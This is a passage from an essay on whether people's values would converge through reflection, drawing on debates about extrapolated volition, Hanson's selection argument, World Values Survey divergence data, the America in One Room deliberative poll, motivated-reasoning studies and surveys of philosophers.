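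Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere raise a different objection in a 2025 essay that compares society to a patchwork quilt. They reject the "axiom of rational convergence", the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions. They regard lasting disagreement as normal and want AI systems to follow norms that suit each community and situation. This would let the camp share its meat and the city punish nepotism. It would help less if the camp member moved to the city and hired his cousin, or if some of the camp's own members objected to its rule. Communities would then need a way to settle disputes that cross their boundaries, though they could agree on one without agreeing about what is ultimately good.

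### One powerful person's extrapolated values

CEV has some protection against individual cruelty, because other people's wishes would oppose it. The 2026 essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* considers a case without that protection, in which an AI extrapolates one ruler's values and acts on them. It argues that nearly any human's reflective values would produce a much better world than an empty universe or one governed by inhuman values. It does not claim that all humans would converge, and its author would rather have their own values extrapolated than Putin's.

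One argument is that rulers do many terrible things to keep power, and would have no need to do them if their power were secure. They also have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty. A ruler might torture an enemy forever, which would be dreadful, but he would be unlikely to create trillions of copies of that enemy to torture. The author also thinks that if a ruler wanted admirers, the most efficient ones would probably be unable to suffer.

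Readers replied that some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake. A religious zealot might want sinners in hell even after losing his belief in God, because hell had become part of his idea of justice. A selfish ruler might have no interest in filling the universe with happy people. He could save most of its resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court of victims, leaving little good to outweigh the cruelty. One reader thought an AI under Putin's control would be worse than extinction. The author answered that most people want children and grandchildren, who would eventually fill the cosmos, and that people could discard cruelty on reflection even if it is part of human nature. A longer reply, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, appeared in May 2026.

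Both sides appeal to shared human psychology. If everyone has the machinery for love and friendship, everyone probably also has the machinery for vengeance and domination. The similarity of human minds gives no reason to think that reflection would strengthen the first and weaken the second. Yudkowsky's Fred gives up his plan to kill Steve because he already wishes he didn't hate anyone, but another man might be proud of his hatred and regret only that he hadn't acted on it sooner.

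### Selection instead of reflection

Robin Hanson describes a way for values to converge without anyone being persuaded. In *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), he argued that people now live in an unusually rich period in which their behaviour strays far from what selection favours, and that this will not last. If people with different values compete for long enough, those whose values help them survive, reproduce and gather resources will make up a growing share of the population.

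He thinks this will favour people who plan for the distant future. Suppose patient families own 1 percent of the world's wealth and reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 5 percent a year. The other families spend more, and their wealth grows by 3 percent. The patient families will own half of all wealth after about 240 years and 99 percent after about 480, even if the impatient families never change their minds about anything.

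Selection would not necessarily make everybody alike, as the hawk-dove game shows. It also takes time, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that patient values may not have time to prevail if people soon make the most important decisions about the future and those decisions last. And selection for patience would not determine what people are patient for. The families in the example would come to own nearly everything whether they were saving to feed the poor, to spread their religion or to build more shrines to themselves.

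## What happens to values when people learn, deliberate and grow richer

We can't test directly whether reflection would make people's values converge, because nobody has observed a person reflecting under ideal conditions. But researchers have measured the values of people who become richer and better educated, people who spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers, and people who think about ethics for a living. These situations resemble ideal reflection to different degrees.

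### Prosperity and emancipative values

The longest international record of values comes from the World Values Survey, whose researchers have interviewed people around the world in seven waves since 1981. Much of the research using this survey tests modernization theory, the idea that industry and modern technology make societies more alike. Some modernization theorists expected the end of the Cold War to spread a "universal civilization" that put individual rights first (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024, *Worldwide divergence of values*).

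The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought that prosperity changes people's values and that contact between countries is not enough to do so. In his view, people value obedience to the group when their survival is uncertain, and care more about autonomy and self-expression when they can take survival for granted. Christian Welzel calls the values of autonomy and self-expression "emancipative", and adds that people who hold them go on to demand a say in government.

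*Cultures and Persons* describes evidence that emancipative values rose in almost every nation sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Welzel also found that, in 49 nations, growing wealth and more emancipative values each predicted the other. He extrapolated some of the figures for early years from later trends. *Emancipating Sexuality* used the survey waves from 1981 to 2008 and reports that the rise continued in the 2011 to 2014 wave.

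If Inglehart is right, people in poor countries should come to share the values of people in rich ones as they become rich themselves.

### Divergence across 76 countries

Jackson and Medvedev tested whether countries' values were becoming more alike, using answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in at least two survey waves. They chose 40 questions asked in every wave, such as whether divorce is justifiable and whether children should learn obedience. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured the spread of those averages in each wave, which would shrink if countries were converging.

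The spread between countries grew on 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first wave and the last, it increased by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on the importance of obedience in children. Countries diverged more on questions more closely linked to emancipative values (correlation 0.54), but a question's link to religion and tradition made no clear difference.

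Across all 40 questions, the average distance between a country and the world median rose only slightly, by about 0.003 per wave, or less than 0.02 over the whole period on the 0-to-1 scale.

The survey also added countries over time, so the spread could have grown just because the sample became more varied. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with the 18 countries that had taken part in at least five waves and found the same trend. They also found that, among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s but did not move further apart in the 2010s.

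### Moving the same way and growing further apart

Emancipative values can rise worldwide while the gap between countries widens. Between Australia's first and latest surveys, the average answer on whether divorce is justifiable rose from 0.45 to 0.74. In Pakistan it rose only from 0.10 to 0.15, so the gap between the two countries grew from 0.35 to 0.59.

Whether two societies have diverged can also depend on whether we compare absolute or relative changes. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong was about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. Over those years, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30, but acceptance rose by about half in each place, so the relative change was about the same.

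A widening gap may be temporary too. Suppose two countries follow the same S-shaped path towards accepting divorce, and one is 40 years behind the other. In year *t*, the share of people who accept it is

1/(1 + e^(−0.05(*t* − *m*)))

where *m* is the year in which the country reaches 50 percent. If that is 2000 in the first country and 2040 in the second, we get these figures:

| Year | First country | Second country | Gap in percentage points |
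|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 27% | 5% | 22 |
| 2000 | 50% | 12% | 38 |
| 2020 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 2040 | 88% | 50% | 38 |
| 2060 | 95% | 73% | 22 |
| 2080 | 98% | 88% | 10 |

A researcher with data from 1980 to 2020 would see the gap double and might think the countries were diverging permanently. The real divergence has slowed, as we would expect if some countries were beginning to catch up.

But a time lag can't explain all the differences between countries. Between the first surveys and the latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average answers in Asia and Africa hardly changed. In Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values, but Jackson and Medvedev found no such clear relationship in Asia or Africa.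 They suggest that wealth may affect values differently in different regions. This fits the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt's theory of "multiple modernities", that countries modernize in their own ways.

Some countries did converge. The association between living close together and having similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh, although the first figure comes from only 11 countries. Distant places sometimes became more alike on particular questions too. The share of people in Hong Kong who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19 to 52 percent between 2000 and 2021, while in Canada it fell from 53 to 47 percent.

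These trends are far from ideal reflection. Interviewers question different people in each survey wave, so a country's average can change as older people die, even if nobody changes their mind. People may also judge the same practice differently because its consequences differ. If divorce leaves a woman destitute in one country but not in another, two people equally concerned for wives could disagree about whether it is justifiable.

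### A weekend in Dallas

Deliberative polls come closer to reflection, because the same people answer questions before and after they hear the arguments. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called America in One Room. In September 2019, the researchers brought 526 registered voters, chosen to represent the country, to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend.

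The voters received briefing papers that experts with opposing views had checked. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 in confidential questionnaires. Nobody asked them to reach a consensus. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions but received no briefing and did not join the discussions.

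The parties started out extremely polarized on 26 of the proposals. At least 15 percent of one party gave the lowest possible rating, at least 15 percent of the other gave the highest, and most people with an opinion sided with the extreme members of their own party. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the parties' averages moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26. Republicans shifted by as much as 40 percentage points on the toughest immigration measures, and so did Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution.

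People who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation here because it would have affected the control group too, and that group's answers hardly changed. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, reports that party polarization fell significantly on 22 of the 47 proposals. The effect therefore seems to have been concentrated on the issues where the parties had been furthest apart.

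Fishkin and colleagues combined each participant's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. They surveyed the participants again ten months later, in July 2020:

| Issue | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
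| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The averages show how quickly opinions reverted, but not how far apart people were. By July, about 70 percent of the shift on immigration and about 85 percent of the shifts on the economy and foreign policy had disappeared. The change on health care mostly lasted, but the long-term effects on policy views seemed to disappear when participants were compared with the control group. A year later, participants still differed from the control group in whom they intended to vote for and in how they voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a lasting increase in participants' political engagement.

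They argue that the reversion does not discredit the opinions people held at the end of the weekend. The participants had just weighed balanced arguments, and then they went home to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign. That is a good reason to prefer the advice they gave on immigration policy that Sunday. But if the discussions had uncovered values the participants already shared, we might expect more of the change to last.

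### Facts, policies and values

Because the participants rated policies, their answers could change without any change in their values. A Republican might stop supporting mass deportation after learning how much it would cost, yet care as much about border control as before. Or he might get to know the child of immigrants in his discussion group and come to care more about families like hers. His rating could fall by the same amount in either case.

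The participants learned facts over the weekend, but Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion therefore seems to matter. It might change opinions by exposing people to better arguments, or by making them like and trust people they disagree with. Both explanations are plausible, since hostility between supporters of the two parties also fell sharply in Dallas.

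The definition of agreement also matters. In the 2021 study, the parties count as less polarized if they end up on the same side of an issue, even if their averages are further apart. Suppose Republicans move from 4 to 6 on a proposal while Democrats move from 6 to 9. Both parties would now vote for it, although the gap between them would have grown from 2 points to 3.

### Partisans who know more

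Outside such carefully designed meetings, better-informed people sometimes disagree more. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines about topics such as climate change and human evolution. The researchers found little sign of this pattern for genetically modified food.

Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) proposed that people use their reasoning skills to defend what their own side believes. They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary experiment. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. More people improved with the cream, but the rate of improvement was lower, 75 percent compared with 84 percent without it. Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to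 notice the lower rate.

In another version, the same figures were presented as crime data from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those who were weak at arithmetic and 45 points among those who were strong.

Later studies cast doubt on the role of numerical skill. In a preregistered replication, where researchers commit to their analysis in advance, Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) found little sign that numerate people were more biased. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. The correlations in surveys may instead arise because people who follow politics closely know what their party says about climate change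 and may have learned different facts from the sources they trust.

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that correcting people could make them hold their mistaken beliefs more firmly. Fishkin and colleagues cite this "backfire effect" as a reason not to rely on information alone. But Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that backfired. In three experiments, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) likewise found no evidence that arguments against people's views strengthened those views.

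The best evidence therefore indicates that people generally move towards the information they receive, whichever side they are on. This does not guarantee that their views will converge. If a report on the death penalty moves supporters and opponents by one point in the same direction, they will be as far apart as before.

### Philosophers' disagreement

If a few years of careful thought were enough to produce agreement, we would expect moral philosophers to agree, since they have spent years on the relevant arguments and have mostly read the same ones.

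In 2020, 1,785 philosophers completed the PhilPapers Survey, about 23 percent of those invited. They could choose more than one theory of ethics, and 37 percent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which emphasises good character. The figure was 32 percent for deontology, which emphasises duties, and 31 percent for consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. None of the three theories gained ground between 2009 and 2020. In comparable departments, the share who chose only consequentialism fell from 24 to 21 percent, the share who chose only deontology fell from 26 to 23 percent, and the share who chose only virtue ethics stayed at 18 percent. The share of remaining philosophers, including those who combined theories or skipped the question, rose from 32 to 38 percent.

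They agreed more about some practical questions. About 82 percent thought abortion in the first three months is ordinarily permissible, and 75 percent thought capital punishment impermissible. But they were almost evenly divided about eating meat, which 48 percent considered ordinarily permissible and 45 percent did not.

It is hard to know how much of this pattern comes from reflection, because people choose to become philosophers and universities choose whom to hire. About 80 percent of the survey's respondents belonged to the analytic tradition, which dominates philosophy in English-speaking countries, and about half were American. They may have agreed about abortion and capital punishment before they studied ethics. Such selection might also explain why 78 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Believers are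 probably more likely to enter the field, although studying it could also change people's minds.

Selection could also exaggerate disagreement. Philosophers build careers by finding objections and defending distinctive positions, and a student who thinks consequentialism is obviously correct may prefer to work for a charity instead. Philosophers' thinking is also far from ideal. In the survey, the order of two questions about runaway trolleys affected their answers. Among those who gave a definite answer, about 89 percent would divert the trolley to save five people when the questions came in one order, compared with 78 percent in the other.

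The continuing split over theories is good evidence that years of reading and argument do not reliably produce agreement, even among people with similar training. It is weaker evidence about whether reflection would produce agreement without human limits on time, memory and impartiality.

Reflection might also change what people say is right without changing what they want. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. The ethicists had somewhat stricter opinions on some issues, such as eating meat and giving to charity. But they didn't behave significantly better than both other groups on any of the eight issues in the study, which included voting, donating blood and replying to students' emails. If two ethicists came to agree that they should give away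 a tenth of their income, only one of them might do it.

### Agreement and disagreement without reflection

Even where values converge, reflection may not be the reason. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of polygamy among the Mormons. It was a defining practice of their church until the US government put the church under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation that Mormons should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A survey could find that they agree with other Americans about polygamy without revealing that the agreement began under government pressure.

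The essay considers several explanations for the spread of liberal values, none of which requires anyone to have thought harder about ethics. The spread may have been a historical accident that might have gone the other way if Germany had won the Second World War. Societies with liberal values may do better in a modern economy. Or countries that want to trade and avoid war may have reasons to adopt similar norms.

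Shared institutions and media could have similar effects. Jackson and Medvedev cite research that found the values of European Union members becoming more alike while diverging from those of Central Asian countries. They also cite a study that found that more educated people around the world are culturally closer to Americans. Education might help people think for themselves, but it might also teach them American values. The evidence that mass media changes values is weaker. People often prefer local programmes, and those who watch foreign ones do not clearly adopt foreign values.

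Persistent disagreement is also ambiguous, because people rarely have the same information. Some governments restrict foreign news, and American partisans often choose news that suits them and may have little idea what the other side thinks. Two neighbours who have watched different channels for twenty years may disagree about immigration because they want different things for their country, or because one has heard mainly about crimes by immigrants and the other mainly about immigrant families. To find out which, a researcher would have to give both the same facts and make sure they believed them.
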